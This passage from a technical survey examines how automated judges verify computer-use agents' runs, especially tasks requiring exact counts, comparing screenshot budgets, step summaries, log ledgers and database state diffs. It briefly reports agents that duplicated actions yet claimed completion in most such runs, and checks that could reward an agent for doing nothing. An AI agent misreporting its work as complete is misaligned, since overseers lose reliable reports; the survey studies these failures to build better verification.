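The model that scores relevance sees all twelve confirmation pages but passes on only a score for each. If it also recorded the supplier's name, a program could count the distinct names. Counting the high scores would be less reliable, because one confirmation can stay on the screen for several steps and be counted more than once.

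### Smaller frame budgets

Other judges have room for even fewer screenshots. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-ran simplified versions of three of them to compare with their own judge, which actively looks for evidence. TRM reads all the agent's thoughts and actions but only the last three screenshots. CUAJudge checks up to six key points against up to six screenshots, and OS-Themis checks up to four milestones against up to eight. CUAJudge and OS-Themis always include the first and last screenshots, so one place goes to a screenshot taken before the agent has done anything.

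The table gives the largest number of confirmations that could reach each judge if every confirmation has its own screen. These limits are again inferred from the designs.

| Judge | Screenshots it receives | Most confirmations it can see, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, simplified | Last 3 | 3 |
| CUAJudge, simplified | Up to 6 | 5 |
| OS-Themis, simplified | Up to 8 | 7 |
| OS-Themis with its original budget | Up to 12 | 11 |
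| Universal Verifier, one criterion, $k = 5$ | 5 | 5 |
| Universal Verifier, one criterion per supplier | 5 for each | 12 |
| WebJudge | All that score at least 3 | 12 |

Sun and colleagues restored OS-Themis's original budget of twelve screenshots and six milestones to check that reducing it had not put the judge at an unfair disadvantage. The average of its success recall and fail recall rose only from 74.2% to 75.9%. Giving another judge more of the final screenshots improved its accuracy on hard runs but made only a modest difference overall. A few well-placed screenshots are probably enough for most tasks in these tests, so an average over many kinds of task can hide a complete failure on the few that require twelve separate pieces of evidence.

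Some rules select screenshots from moments when something changes. The rule in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of why phone agents fail, always keeps the first and last screenshots. It then adds screenshots from steps next to errors, steps where the agent begins to repeat an action, and steps where it switches to a different type of action. One version keeps at most six screenshots and fills any spare places with ones chosen at even intervals.

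This is a sensible way to find out where a run went wrong, but it works badly for counting. If the rule treats a series of twelve messages as a repetition, it selects the start of the series rather than each message. Even spacing would also miss most of them. If 12 of 72 screenshots show confirmations, six evenly spaced screenshots would include about one confirmation on average. The study's quick first stage sees only the last three screenshots, but its prompt requires the model to pass the case on whenever the evidence is incomplete. A judge that can view only a few screenshots could use the same safeguard for any task that asks for more items than that.

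### When later screenshots are better

The Universal Verifier's preference for later screenshots works well for the notebooks. When the agent adds nine and then removes two, both cart pages are highly relevant, but only the later one shows the final quantity. The preference also helps with the delivery form, where an early screenshot shows empty fields that the agent later fills.

It does not work for the messages, because a later confirmation does not replace an earlier one. If all twelve pages get the same score, the tie-break keeps the pages for suppliers eight to twelve and drops the first seven. The judge would then miss a failure at the third supplier, even one clearly shown in an error message, unless the error page scored high enough to be selected.

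The pruning rule can discard evidence even when there is room for it. Suppose the first three websites confirm a message with a small banner, which the model scores at 4, and the fourth opens a full "Thank you" page, which it scores at 9. The verifier can then ignore the first three screenshots, whatever the value of $k$. Rosset and colleagues consider it safe to skip such screenshots. It usually is when checking a final state, because the later page supersedes the earlier ones, but the rule should be off when checking a history of events.

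The same goes for lists that the agent scrolls through once. The last three of the four cart screenshots described earlier show rows 6 to 23, so a judge that reads only those three misses the first five rows, although every row was in the final cart. Choosing later screenshots over earlier ones is reliable only when the later ones show the same part of the page again.

### What the Universal Verifier achieved

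Rosset and colleagues compared the three designs on CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark of human-labelled runs by the web agent Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled one set of 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled another set of 106. The table gives each design's results for judging whether the agent achieved the user's goal. Kappa is agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance.

| Judge and model | False positive rate, 140 runs | False negative rate, 140 runs | Kappa, 140 runs | False positive rate, 106 runs | False negative rate, 106 runs | Kappa, 106 runs |
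|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failed runs in one set and 8% in the other, compared with 22% to 60% for the two older designs with their original models. But it also rejected almost a third of successful runs in each set. This may be an acceptable trade-off when training an agent, because accepting a failed run rewards failed work.

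Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the design rather than the model, because switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 improved their kappa only modestly, and in one case lowered it. Their explanation is right about overall agreement but less so about false acceptances. On the first set, changing the model alone cut the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10%, though it also made the judge reject many more successful runs.

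Tests with other models help to separate the effect of the design from that of the model. With GPT-4o throughout, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the failed runs in the first set, somewhat less than the 45% that WebVoyager's judge accepted with the same model. Its kappa was much higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.31. The design therefore improves the balance between false positives and false negatives, but a false positive rate near zero also requires a strong and cautious model.

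The annotators of the second set first judged each run on their own, then could change their judgements after reading the verifier's verdict and detailed reasoning. The results in the table use the later labels, which are therefore not independent of the verifier. Against the annotators' first judgements, the verifier's kappa was 0.39 and its false negative rate was 62%. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Some of these were real corrections. For example, one annotator had accepted a run in which the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user.

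None of these figures isolates quantity errors. The benchmark does not report separate results for tasks that require a specific number of items or repetitions. Rosset and colleagues sort the agents' mistakes into types, but they put miscounting in the same category as arithmetic errors and misreading. If tasks with a required count are rare in the benchmark, a judge could have a false positive rate of 1% over all tasks and still accept many of the runs that missed one of twelve suppliers.

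### Summaries in place of screenshots

A judge can also turn every screenshot into text and read the text. This avoids a fixed number of places. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built CRATE on this principle in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*. For step $i$, a vision-language model receives the task, the screenshot $s_{i-1}$ from before the action, and the action $a_i$. It writes a description $c_i$ of everything on the screen that is relevant to the task and a description $e_i$ of what the action does. After $n$ steps, the model reads

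$$(c_1, e_1), \dots, (c_n, e_n)$$

together with the task and the final screenshot. It lists the conditions that the task states and looks for clear evidence of each. If any condition is unmet or unclear, it must reject the run.

In one of the paper's examples, the task was to open two articles, and the agent opened only one. CRATE detected this from its step descriptions, while a rival judge, SPA-Bench, did not account for the required number and accepted the run. This is a single case with a small count, but the descriptions did preserve the information needed to check the count.

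Yang and colleagues also tested removing the summaries, using 62 runs on a real phone, of which 24 succeeded and 38 failed. The error counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| What the judge receives | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: false acceptances | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: false rejections | GPT-4o: false acceptances | GPT-4o: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step summaries and final screenshot | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
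| All screenshots and actions | 26 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Final screenshot only | 2 | 9 | 1 | 13 |

Given all the screenshots at once, Qwen accepted 26 of the 38 failed runs, so it had the evidence but could not use it well. Summaries reduced that number to eight. For GPT-4o, they prevented only one error, which suggests that models that handle long inputs better gain less from summaries. *EVIDENT* also reports an advantage for text, with the larger Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge. Extracting the evidence from each screenshot before judging brought its verdicts closer to human verdicts than three methods that used the raw images, especially on longer runs. But the extracted text limits how good the verdict can be.

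If one of twelve summaries omits a confirmation, the judge counts only eleven and cannot recover the missing one unless the final screenshot happens to show it. A summary can also keep an event but drop the detail that identifies it. For example, "The site confirms that it received the message" does not name the supplier, so the judge cannot recognise duplicates.

Another weakness of CRATE is that it describes an action's effect from the screenshot taken before the action. When the agent clicks "Send", the model predicts the result without the screenshot that shows it. If the website rejects the message, the error appears only in the next screenshot. The next step's summary may mention the error, since the model should describe whatever is relevant to the task, but the model writes that summary without access to the previous prediction. The judge then has to recognize that the error in the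 second summary means the message described in the first was not sent. Describing each action from the screenshots before and after it would be safer for counting, but would require processing more images.

### Judging a run in segments

The judge in *GUIDE* summarises whole subtasks. A language model first divides the run into subtasks, using only the text of the actions. A vision-language model then examines each subtask with its screenshots, rates it a success, a partial success or a failure, and explains the rating. Finally, a model reads these reports and decides on the whole task. On 932 shopping runs, this method reached 95.8% accuracy overall, compared with 90.5% for WebJudge. Its accuracy stayed between 93% and 98% for runs of every length.

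Dividing the run into segments makes each count smaller and easier to check, as when twelve suppliers in one run become three in each of four segments. But neighboring segments share a screenshot at their boundary, so the model could count a confirmation there twice, just as it could a cart row that appears in two overlapping screenshots. To avoid this, Zhai and colleagues give the model the full list of subtasks when it examines each segment.

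Missing work is harder to catch. The segments divide up what the agent did, so a supplier it never contacted may have no segment. Every report could then record a success, and the final model would have to compare the reports with the original request to detect that they cover only eleven suppliers.

All of these judges choose what to pass on before it is clear what the verdict will depend on. *AgentHorizon* (2026) distinguishes a direct judge, which receives a fixed version of the history in one request, from an agentic judge, which can use tools to look up any observation. If the summaries name eleven of twelve required suppliers, an agentic judge can search the screenshots for the twelfth. It has less reason to search when the summaries wrongly name all twelve. For a quantity requirement, it should therefore check the screenshots for each item even when the total seems right.

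## Counting actions from the step log

Some judges receive the complete list of actions even when they see only a few screenshots, so they could count from the log instead. Suppose the log for the notebooks contains seven clicks on "Add to cart". One click fails, one registers twice, and the agent later removes a notebook. The cart then holds six notebooks, one fewer than the office manager wanted. To reach six, a judge has to read what changed after each click, which this shop shows as an item count next to its cart icon.

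| Step | Action | Items before | Items after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Click "Add to cart" | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | Click "Add to cart" | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 6 | Click "Add to cart", error message | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Click "Add to cart" | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 8 | Click "Add to cart" | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 9 | Click "Add to cart" | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 10 | Click "Add to cart" | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 12 | Click "Remove" | 7 | 6 | −1 |

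The clicks are attempts, and the changes in the last column are their effects. A judge that counts attempts gets seven and accepts the failed run. A judge that counts successful attempts gets the correct count, six, only because it misses both the extra notebook at step 7 and the removal at step 12, and these errors cancel. If the agent had not removed anything, the same judge would still count six and wrongly reject a cart of seven.

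### Recording the effect beside the action

Some software reports the effects of actions directly. The interface in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) returns either the fields that an action changed, such as a checkbox that went from false to true, or a note that nothing visibly changed. A judge with such a log can add up the last column of the table without looking at screenshots.

Most logs lack this information, but a model can reconstruct some of it. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) built Behavior Judge, a system that gives a vision-language model each action with the screenshots from before and after it. The system takes the second screenshot three seconds after the action to give slow pages time to respond. For clicks, it marks the position on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged view of that area from the second. The model then describes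 what the action changed. CRATE, by contrast, predicts an action's effect from the earlier screenshot alone.

Behavior Judge uses these descriptions to choose the best of several runs of the same task. With ten runs per task by an agent based on GPT-5 Mini, the chosen run succeeded 60.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% when the model described each screenshot separately and 56.0% when the judge was given only screenshots. This supports recording effects but does not measure counting, because the tasks were of all kinds and choosing among runs is easier than deciding whether a single run met a required count. Wrong descriptions caused eight of the 12 remaining bad choices that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues analysed, in one case because the model missed a minus sign.

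An action can take effect without changing the screen. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) notes in its prompt that a correct click sometimes changes nothing visible, as when a user picks a colour before drawing.

### When the reply and the effect differ

Agents that call tools instead of clicking get a reply from the service, but the reply can be misleading too. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the response channel, which carries the reply to the agent, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. They describe four ways in which the two can diverge:

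- The reply times out after the service has started or even finished the action.
- The action works, but a check made straight afterwards still shows the old state.
- Only part of a larger action takes effect, and the reply may still report success.
- The action fails because someone else has changed the data since the agent last looked.

A service might report success for a batch of twelve messages after sending only seven. A judge that counts replies reporting success would then accept the run.

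Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often such faults lead to duplicates. The experiments used six simulated services, including email and billing, and a program compared each run with a record of every effect that occurred. When a service carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the first request was merely delayed, the same check found nothing, and they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicates.

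Delayed requests are particularly hard for a judge to count. The log might show a timeout, a search of the sent mail that finds nothing, and a second attempt that succeeds. The supplier may have received two messages, though the natural reading is one, and the log could look the same if the first message had never left. Li proves that an agent cannot avoid duplicates in this situation just by checking unless it knows how long a request can take. A judge with only these log entries therefore cannot tell the two cases apart either. A double delivery is even harder to detect, because the log then shows one call and one success.

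An idempotency key is a label that makes a service carry out a request at most once. If two attempts to send a message carry the same key, the judge can count them as one message. When Li made keys available for every action that could otherwise create duplicates, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Without keys, the judge needs the application's own records to determine how many messages were sent.

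Li also counts how often each required effect occurred during the run and how many instances remained at the end. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the counts are two and one. In the cart example, the agent added seven notebooks and six remained. The notebook task depends on how many instances remained, while the supplier task depends on how often the effect occurred.

### Reading a log that contains many events

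The largest tests of how well models answer questions about agents' logs use *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which collected runs from six areas, including web navigation, software engineering and simulated households. Annotators wrote twelve questions about each run, 2,496 in all, and made sure that the log contained the evidence for each answer. They had no access to the applications' internal state, so their answers are based only on the log. GPT-5.2 answered 72.26% of the questions correctly. Systems that compress a log or search it for similar passages often did worse than a model that simply read the log.

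In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, Yang and colleagues used these runs to study access and aggregation separately. In a 150-step log, a question about a single drawer opening may have an aggregation load of one, while a question about how often the agent took each type of action has a load of 150. If a question asks for two totals, their loads are added, so a question that requires counting seven openings and five closings has a load of 12.

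Yang and colleagues first tested a method that stores every step word for word and selects up to 26,000 tokens of the log for each question. Its accuracy was 77.1% on questions with a load between one and five, but 10.0% on questions with a load above 100. These loads are estimates because they come from queries that a model wrote, so they also built a controlled test of 645 questions about 66 household and software runs. For this test, a program extracted the exact events and answers from the raw logs.

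The drop in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 100% at 14 events to 80% at 53, comes from 20 of the household runs, for which every relevant step fitted into the model's input. Qwen3-32B counted how often the agent went to a location during the first quarter of the run, the first half, and the whole run. It scored 85% on the first half, which averaged 27 events. The model saw the same text each time, so only the number of events to count changed. But with 20 runs, the difference between 85% and 80% is a single answer. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 95%, 100% and 90%, so the size of the decline depends on the model. These events were also easy to recognise because each began with the same words, whereas it is harder to decide whether a click on "Send" delivered a message.

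The full set of questions shows a much larger gap between methods.

| Method, with Qwen3-32B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model reads the log directly | 49.3% |
| The model reads selected steps | 82.8% |
| A fixed program counts the steps by tool | 89.9% |
| The model writes a query and a program runs it | 93.8% |
| The researchers write the query and a program runs it | 94.9% |

Truncation caused much of the accuracy loss from direct reading. The software logs were all too long for the model's input, so it received only the beginning and end of each. On the household questions where every relevant step was visible, direct reading was right about 88% of the time. A model with a larger context window would avoid much of the truncation, so the gap between 49.3% and 93.8% is weak evidence of how well current models count.

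These experiments test question answering over agents' logs, not judges' verdicts. A judge must also work out from the task what to count, then decide whether the result is enough. Grading the answers did involve a similar decision, since a model compared each answer with the correct one. Yang and colleagues read the 47 answers where the model's decision differed from a simple program's. In 36 cases the model had accepted a wrong answer, typically a count that was one or two too low.

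### Separating the question from the counting

The method that reached 93.8% is called TallyMem. It has four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, TallyMem turns the log into a ledger with one row per step. A program fills in the step number, the tool and the action. A model adds the targets, the outcome and any changes. It must support each outcome with a quotation from the log, and if a program cannot find the quotation there, the outcome becomes "unknown".
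2. When a question arrives, a model writes a query with a scope, a condition and an operation. The operations include counting rows, listing them, finding the first or last one, and grouping them by tool, target or outcome.
3. A program applies the query to every row in the ledger. The model does none of the counting.
4. The program returns the result with the conditions it used and the numbers of the matching steps. The model uses this evidence to write its answer.

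For the twelve supplier messages, a suitable query would be:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Scope | All steps |
| Condition | The action is "send" or "submit", and the outcome is "success" |
| Operation | Group by target |

The result lists each supplier with the number of messages and the steps at which the agent sent them. If the agent wrote to one supplier twice and missed another, the list has eleven names, one of them with a count of two. Counting the matching rows instead would give twelve and hide the mistake. The query language cannot compare two lists, so a separate program should check the names against the office manager's list.

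Putting the twelve names into the condition could fail on exactly the run that the judge needs to reject, even though it looks safer. TallyMem discards a query if any of its search terms is missing from the relevant column of the ledger, because the term may be misspelled and an empty result may not be a true zero. If the agent never contacted the twelfth supplier, that supplier's name might not appear in the column, and the judge would get no result instead of the correct answer, eleven. A system built for judging would have to distinguish a true zero from a count it can't determine.

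The ledger must also record the right target for the query to work. A click may name only the "Send" button, so the model that fills in the row has to take the supplier from the page. The query would treat "Miller Paper" in one row and "Miller Paper Ltd" in another as two suppliers. Yang and colleagues found that inconsistent target names were the main reason computed evidence sometimes made an answer worse.

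A row that records one step may record more than one effect. TallyMem's rows can hold several targets, so grouping still works if the agent sends one email to twelve suppliers. But TallyMem cannot add up quantities. In the notebook example, it could count successful additions but would need a sum operation to add the +2 for step 7. A single step can also contain different kinds of action. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of a shop assistant's reply that both lists the available options and asks the customer to authorise a change. Its annotation scheme therefore allows several records for one message. It also allows a single record to cover several tool calls that together carry out one action.

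### How much the program helps

On the full AMA-Bench, Qwen3-32B reached 65.0% by reading the log directly, 69.8% with selected steps and 71.1% with TallyMem. The overall gain is small because most questions involve few events. In a set of 630 questions that mostly ask for counts, sequences or changes, accuracy at loads above 100 rose from 2.7% without the program to 48.6% with it, although only 37 questions had loads that high. At loads of 1 to 15, accuracy was 72.9% without the program and 71.2% with it.

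Asking gpt-oss-120b to list the relevant steps before answering raised its accuracy on the 630 questions from 68.9% to 74.0%, about the same as the 73.0% it reached with TallyMem. At loads of 1 to 15, the list did slightly better than TallyMem, at 80.6% compared with 76.9%. At loads above 100, accuracy with the list was only 18.9%, compared with 62.2% for TallyMem. A list may therefore be enough for twelve supplier messages, a number that is also far below most models' counting capacity, but a program is much more useful when a task involves hundreds of events.

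Yang and colleagues also tried the method on the histories of 99 software repositories, where accuracy rose from 35.2% with selected steps to 49.0%. The largest gains came on questions about the order of files and the past values of a setting. On counting questions, direct reading scored slightly higher (52.5% versus 47.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What the query gets wrong

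When a program does the counting, most of the remaining mistakes concern what to count. TallyMem gave 214 wrong answers to the 630 questions. In 66 of these cases it had no computed evidence to offer. Yang and colleagues traced the other 148:

| Source of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| The query did not express what the question asked | 51 |
| The reference answer or the grading was wrong | 42 |
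| The ledger was wrong or inconsistent | 21 |
| The evidence was sufficient, but the model answered wrongly | 21 |
| The error was in a part of the answer that the query did not cover | 11 |
| Unclear | 2 |

None of the errors came from running the query. Of the 51 faulty queries, 36 selected the wrong events. For example, a search for "drawer 1" also finds "drawer 10" because the program looks for the text anywhere in a field. Grouping by target avoids this error because it keeps complete names separate. Another query counts viewing a file as editing it. When the researchers supplied the correct query for those questions, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 97.2%.

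In 26 of the 51 cases, the question was ambiguous, and the query followed one reasonable reading while the reference answer followed another. A judge faces the same difficulty. For example, "Contact each supplier" might or might not include a supplier whose website lists only a telephone number, and a program cannot decide that by counting.

Repetition does not help much with faulty queries. When Yang and colleagues had the model write five queries for a question, it tended to make the same choice each time. Four other models that received the same faulty evidence answered only 18.1% of these questions correctly, compared with 39.3% of the questions where the evidence was sufficient but the first model had misused it.

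A correct query can also fail if the ledger lacks the information it needs. One set of questions was about how many commands had returned an error code. The ledger did not store these codes, so the queries counted steps marked as failures instead. Some commands return an error code because a search found nothing, and the ledger could mark these as successes. TallyMem got 30.6% of these questions right, and even the researchers' own queries got only 22.2% right.

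Errors in the selected events can also cancel out, as they did in the cart example. If $S$ is the set of steps that the query selects and $S^*$ the set it should select, the error in the count is

$$|S| - |S^*| = |S \setminus S^*| - |S^* \setminus S|,$$

which is the number of extra steps minus the number of missed ones. The step numbers make errors that cancel out possible to find, because a person or another program can look up each one.

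### Free-form code and fixed counters

TallyMem's query language is deliberately limited, so Yang and colleagues also let Qwen3-32B write unrestricted Python programs with access to both the ledger and the original log. These programs were less accurate than TallyMem, scoring 62.1% against 66.0% on the 630 questions and 86.2% against 93.8% on the controlled test. They could have extracted the missing error codes from the log, but none of the 36 programs written for those questions did. Letting the model reason before writing the program lowered accuracy on the 630 questions to 60.2%. Yang and colleagues tried this with only one fairly small model and one prompt, and models that are better at programming might well benefit from the extra freedom.

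A fixed counter can be accurate for one wording of a question and fail on another. The method that selects steps includes a small program that counts actions when a question contains certain phrases, such as "how many times". On household runs, it correctly answered every question that used this phrase to ask about the whole run, but accuracy fell to 46.7% when the same question used "how often". On software runs, the same change lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 8.3%. TallyMem's accuracy was the same for both wordings. A judge should not depend on such phrases, since "message each supplier" also calls for a count but contains neither of them.

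A correct total helps only if the model uses it. In the 20 fully visible household runs, Qwen3-8B sometimes ignored the program's result and counted the steps again. On the longest counts, it was 75% accurate with TallyMem and 90% accurate when it read the log by itself. It is therefore safer to have a program also compare the total with the required number, and to leave the model only the parts of the verdict that need judgement.

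### Combining tallies from separate chunks

If a log is too long to process at once, a judge can divide it into chunks and combine their tallies. How it combines them depends on the quantity. It can add message counts as long as no step belongs to two chunks, but adding counts of distinct suppliers may count the same supplier twice. If the first chunk covers seven suppliers and the second covers six, the total could be anything from seven to thirteen.

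The simplest solution is to keep the names and merge the lists, so that a supplier who appears in both chunks counts once. To count messages, the judge can merge lists of step numbers instead. A step that falls into two overlapping chunks then counts once, while two messages to the same supplier count separately.

An average, by contrast, does not hold enough information to be merged with another. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the lists (0, 2) and (1), which both have an average of 1. Adding a 0 to each list changes the averages to 2/3 and 1/2, so the averages of the parts are not enough to determine the average of the whole. This matters for language models because attention computes weighted averages.

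Song and colleagues instead use HyperLogLog, an established method for estimating the number of distinct items in a fixed amount of memory. A formula converts each name into a number that looks random. Part of this number selects one of 2,048 registers, and the rest determines a rank. Each register keeps the highest rank it has received, so seeing the same name again changes nothing. To merge chunks, a program takes the highest value in each register,

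$$M_j = \max_a M_j^{[a]},$$

where $M_j^{[a]}$ is register $j$ for chunk $a$. The pattern of values across all the registers gives the estimate. Merging as many as 256 chunks gave exactly the same result as processing the whole stream at once. For counts of repeated events, they use a related method, called Count–Min Sketch, whose tallies merge by addition.

The tally takes up only 2 kilobytes, however many records it covers, and its average error in a test with a million records was 1.6%. That is excellent for a count of millions, but for counting the twelve suppliers, a list of their names is smaller and exact. There is also about a 3% chance that two of the twelve names would share one of the tally's 2,048 registers, and the estimate would then probably be eleven.

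Another test measured whether models use a tally correctly. In each of 3,969 tasks, a model had to choose between two answers based on a result such as the number of users who reported an error. With the approximate tally, Qwen 3.6 chose correctly 89.0% of the time and Gemma 4 99.2% of the time. With the exact result, Gemma was always right, but Qwen was still wrong in 7% of tasks, which is another reason to let a program make the comparison.

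On 1,200 of these tasks, both models reached 100% when they wrote code and a program ran it. Song and colleagues used records that already carried the correct user names and categories, so the code did not have to decide what each record meant. Agents' logs rarely come with such labels, which may explain the weaker results for free-form code on those logs.

### When a judge mistakes required repetition for waste

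Besides miscounting actions or effects, a judge can misunderstand why an action occurs more than once. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) asked judges to find unnecessary and missing steps in people's demonstrations of household tasks. A second model then revised each plan according to the judge's comments. The test covered 100 demonstrations with 1,408 actions.

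In one example, the goal was to set a dinner table. The person picked up a plate and placed it on the table, then did the same with a second plate. The judge marked the second "pick up" for removal, although it was needed to set a second place. A planner that followed this advice would leave the table one plate short.

The judge's only input was text, and both objects appeared in the log as "Plate", so the second pickup could reasonably have looked like the person picking up the first plate again. Names such as "plate 1" and "plate 2" would have prevented this confusion. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included an instruction to point out redundant actions but nothing about goals that might require several of the same object.

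The judges were otherwise fairly precise. On a single pass, 85% to 100% of the steps that each of the four models flagged were real errors. Hariharan and colleagues do not report how often the models flagged a necessary repetition, so the plate example shows only that the mistake occurs.

In some kinds of work, repetition is mostly waste. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 7,964 tool calls by an agent answering research questions. A simple rule identified 1,307 as near-duplicates, and a model judged 96.9% of these to be blind retries. Looking up the same fact twice rarely helps, but an agent asked for two plates or seven notebooks has to repeat actions. A judge that has learned from research tasks to treat repetition as waste could therefore reject successful runs on tasks that require a quantity.

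Mechanical rules have a similar weakness. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation. If the shop's item count rises after each click, this rule correctly does not flag the notebook clicks. If the shop displays only "Added to cart" each time, the rule flags seven necessary clicks as a loop.

*LAMB* (2026) gives a better test: an action is redundant only if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and does not prepare a later step. Picking up several objects one after another is therefore not redundant, even when the log entries are identical. The definition also separates two kinds of waste that a count must treat differently. A failed retry repeats an action without fixing the reason it failed, so it adds nothing to the total. A repeated operation is meant to produce an effect that already exists, such as opening an open door.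 For the supplier messages, a judge has to apply the test to each recipient, because the same text is required work when sent to a new supplier but a duplicate when sent to the same supplier twice.

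## Checking the number against the application's own records

If a judge can read the cart itself, it doesn't have to reconstruct the contents from eight clicks. In the notebook example, the shop's database might hold one row for the notebooks, with a quantity of 6. That number already reflects the failed click, the click that registered twice and the removal. A short query on an email program's table of sent mail can also count the distinct recipients without using the step log.

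Stored records can also reveal failures that don't show in screenshots, such as an unsaved form. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window without saving. In an example from *OpenComputer* (2026), the number of filled cells is itself wrong because an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. This is easy to miss in an image, but a program that reads the cells finds only one filled.

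A judge can use a stored total instead of counting actions in the history only if the application records what the task asks about. A cart containing seven items doesn't show whether the agent first added nine and then removed two. If an agent submits contact forms on twelve supplier websites, the only records may be on the suppliers' servers, which the judge cannot access. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a target state in all 507 of its business tasks. This catches duplicate records, but requirements that a database cannot establish need additional checks.

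### Subtracting what was already there

Suppose the cart already holds three notebooks that a colleague added. The office manager asks for seven more, the agent adds seven, and the cart now holds ten. A judge that expects seven notebooks in the cart would reject this correct run. It would also accept a run in which the agent did nothing, if the cart had held seven from the start. To avoid both errors, the judge needs a snapshot of the application's state from before the run.

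Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, built simulated computers for training agents, with checking programs that receive the state from before the run as well as the state after it. A shared function returns only the new rows of a table:

$$\text{new} = \{\, r \in T_1 : \mathrm{id}(r) \notin \mathrm{id}(T_0) \,\},$$

where $T_0$ is the table before the run, $T_1$ the table afterwards, and $\mathrm{id}$ gives the rows' identifiers. In one task, the agent had to put a particular speaker in a shopping cart, and the check looked for a new cart row with that product. It selected rows by product and not by quantity, so a cart with three of the speakers would apparently pass too.

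New rows are not enough if the shop raises the quantity in an existing row from 3 to 10, because then no new row appears. *Agent-Diff* (2026) handles this by comparing the two states and listing all rows that the run added, deleted or updated. Each requirement specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields, and an expected number of rows. The office manager's requests could look like this:

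| Request | Type of change | Condition | Expected rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven notebooks, none in the cart before | Added | The product is the notebook and the quantity is 7 | 1 |
| Seven more notebooks, three in the cart before | Updated | The product is the notebook and the quantity is now 10 | 1 |
| One message to each of twelve suppliers | Added | The recipient is a particular supplier | 1 for each supplier |

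Any other change, such as a thirteenth message or an unwanted stapler, fails the run. *LegacyWorld* (2026) applies a similar rule to patient records in dental software. This kind of check assumes that nobody else changes the data during the run. If a colleague puts a pen in a shared cart while the agent is working, the pen counts as the agent's change.

A snapshot can also be used to test the check itself. Wang and colleagues require every check to fail on the untouched state, since a check that passes there would reward an agent for doing nothing. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests the state before each run for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement while generating training data, a small model trained on the data solved 3% of held-out tasks, compared with 22% when they kept it.

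Whether the judge should subtract the earlier contents depends on the request. *SCOUT* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a correct final state "regardless of how it got there or who did it". This works for "make sure the cart holds seven notebooks", because an agent that finds seven already there has nothing left to do, but for "add seven more" the judge has to subtract the notebooks that were there before.

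### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

VeriCUA, the judge that Sun and colleagues built to look actively for evidence, can work from a recording or inspect the phone or computer on which the agent worked. With access to the machine, it works as follows:

1. **Keep a reference.** On Android, the surrounding software records the applications' storage before the run. Afterwards it saves the state of the whole device, so that every check can start from the same point.
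2. **Inspect the environment.** VeriCUA looks at the installed applications, the relevant folders and the structure of the databases to find out where evidence might be.
3. **Write requirements.** A model turns the user's instruction into separate requirements and marks each as hard, meaning that success depends on it, or soft. It may not add conditions that the instruction doesn't imply. "Take a photo", for example, requires a new image in some standard location, not in one particular folder.
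4. **Choose checks.** For each hard requirement, VeriCUA plans two checks, which use different sources where possible. A check consists of read-only operations, such as a database query or a listing of the elements on the screen, and a condition that their results must satisfy. A program evaluates exact conditions, and a model evaluates those that depend on meaning.
5. **Label each requirement.** One confirmation from a stored source, such as a file or database, makes a requirement "met". Two separate refutations make it "unmet". Anything else leaves it "unknown". The agent's claim that it finished the task can suggest where to look but is not enough to confirm a requirement.
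6. **Combine the labels.** A fixed rule gives the verdict:

$$
\text{verdict} =
\begin{cases}
\text{success} & \text{if every hard requirement is met,}\\
\text{fail} & \text{if any hard requirement is unmet,}\\
\text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The fifth step makes it easier to confirm a requirement than to refute it, which is risky for a count. If the agent saves two videos in different folders, a check that covers only one folder will find exactly one new video and may confirm the requirement. VeriCUA's instructions reduce this risk by recommending broad searches rather than searches of a single location.

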